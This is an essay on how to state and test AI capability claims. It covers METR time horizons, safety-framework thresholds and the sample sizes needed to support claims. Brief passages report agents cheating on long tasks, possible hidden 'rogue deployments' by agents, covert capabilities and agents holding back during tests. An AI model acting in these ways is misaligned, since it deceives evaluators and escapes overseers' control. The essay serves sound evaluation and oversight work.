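METR is known for its 50% time horizon, which is a measure of typical performance. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve of the agent's success rate against task length. In simplified form, for a task that takes a person time $t$,

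$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of one hour means that the agent completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour.

A user who needs reliability needs the horizon at a success rate above 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% ones. For someone worried about rare successes, the relevant horizons are longer. With the same slope, the agent would succeed 10% of the time on tasks about 13 times as long as its 50% horizon, and 1% of the time on tasks about 200 times as long. The 1% figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, so it isn't a reliable forecast. Still, an agent may occasionally complete a task well beyond its 50% horizon.

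The horizon also can't show whether retries would help, because a steady agent and an all-or-nothing agent can have the same horizon. Kwa and colleagues do account for related tasks in their error bars by resampling groups of similar tasks, then tasks within those groups, then attempts at each task. This is the same precaution as keeping all runs from one world together.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on harder new tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A 27-hour horizon on software tasks is therefore no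 evidence of a 27-hour horizon on work that requires the kind of judgment needed to design evaluations.

METR is more cautious still when it reviews other people's risk claims. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. The reviewers' best guess in October was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's report.

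A claim that risk is low mainly because an agent has limited ability is only as strong as the evidence of that limit. It also holds only until the next large improvement in ability.

The difference between noticed and unnoticed failures also matters in an earlier METR project. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation by the company. This claim of inability applies only if someone investigates.

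### Thresholds that don't mention a success rate

AI companies have written safety frameworks that set capability thresholds and describe what the company will do when a model reaches them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

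This definition sets no required success rate or number of attempts. "Can" suggests that one success is enough, but "many" systems and "targets" suggest that the model must succeed on more than one network. The AI Security Institute says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating. That is reasonable if the threshold is about whether such an attack is possible, but much less clear if it is about how widely the ability extends.

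Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that preliminary results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. This standard requires a developer to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which makes sense when a missed danger would do more damage than a false alarm. But a few failures cannot rule out a low success rate, so a company that applied the standard literally would have to treat nearly every model as dangerous. The company therefore has to state how low a success rate it would accept.

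Anthropic's August report states its main claims in words rather than numbers. For example, it says models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act harmfully without being caught, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than believed. The report also changes the threshold for automated AI research. Such changes may be sensible, but readers also need the result under the old threshold to tell whether the models have changed.

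In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is supposed to be reached before the risk becomes high.

A threshold would be easier to test if it specified a number of attempts and a share of worlds. For example, a company could decide to act if an agent given ten attempts at each world succeeds at least once in 10% or more of worlds. An evaluator could then rule out that level at 95% confidence if the agent failed all ten attempts in each of 29 random worlds, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 5%. Ten attempts may be far too few to represent a patient attacker, but stating the number would let people dispute it.

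### Minimum conditions for a claim

To claim that a capability is present, an evaluator needs at least one verified success, because METR found that some apparently successful runs on long tasks were cheating. The evaluator also needs to report the starting conditions and tools, the number of attempts, and the score of a null baseline in the same worlds. To claim that success is likely, the evaluator also needs a success rate over several worlds and an estimate of how many attempts a real attacker or a deployed agent would get.

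A claim that a capability is absent has to meet a higher standard. The evaluator should state an upper bound on the success rate that counts worlds properly, and convert it to a bound for the number of attempts that matter. Someone must have shown that the worlds are solvable and tried hard to get the agent to succeed, including in worlds chosen to be easy. There should also be some evidence that the agent wasn't holding back. The claim should give the date, model and harness, because a newer model may soon overturn it, as happened with NetHack.

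A claim that a capability is growing requires old and new agents to face the same worlds with the same tools, budget and starting point, and an interval for the difference that excludes zero. Ten runs per agent can establish little. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed *The Last Ones*, an earlier and easier network built by the AI Security Institute, in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur about 37% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60% requires about 40 runs of each version. On Zero Energy, the gap was so large that very few runs were needed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so even two failures in two runs by Sol would give a p-value of about 1%, though only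 for that network and those budgets.

Claims that growth is speeding up need even more data, because they compare one trend with another. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures and warns that one of them had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a change in trend reliably. The measures that showed acceleration were mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

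Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The interval excludes 1, so it supports the claim that progress has sped up, but the increase could be anywhere from about 30% to 200%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers can't judge which interpretation is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.
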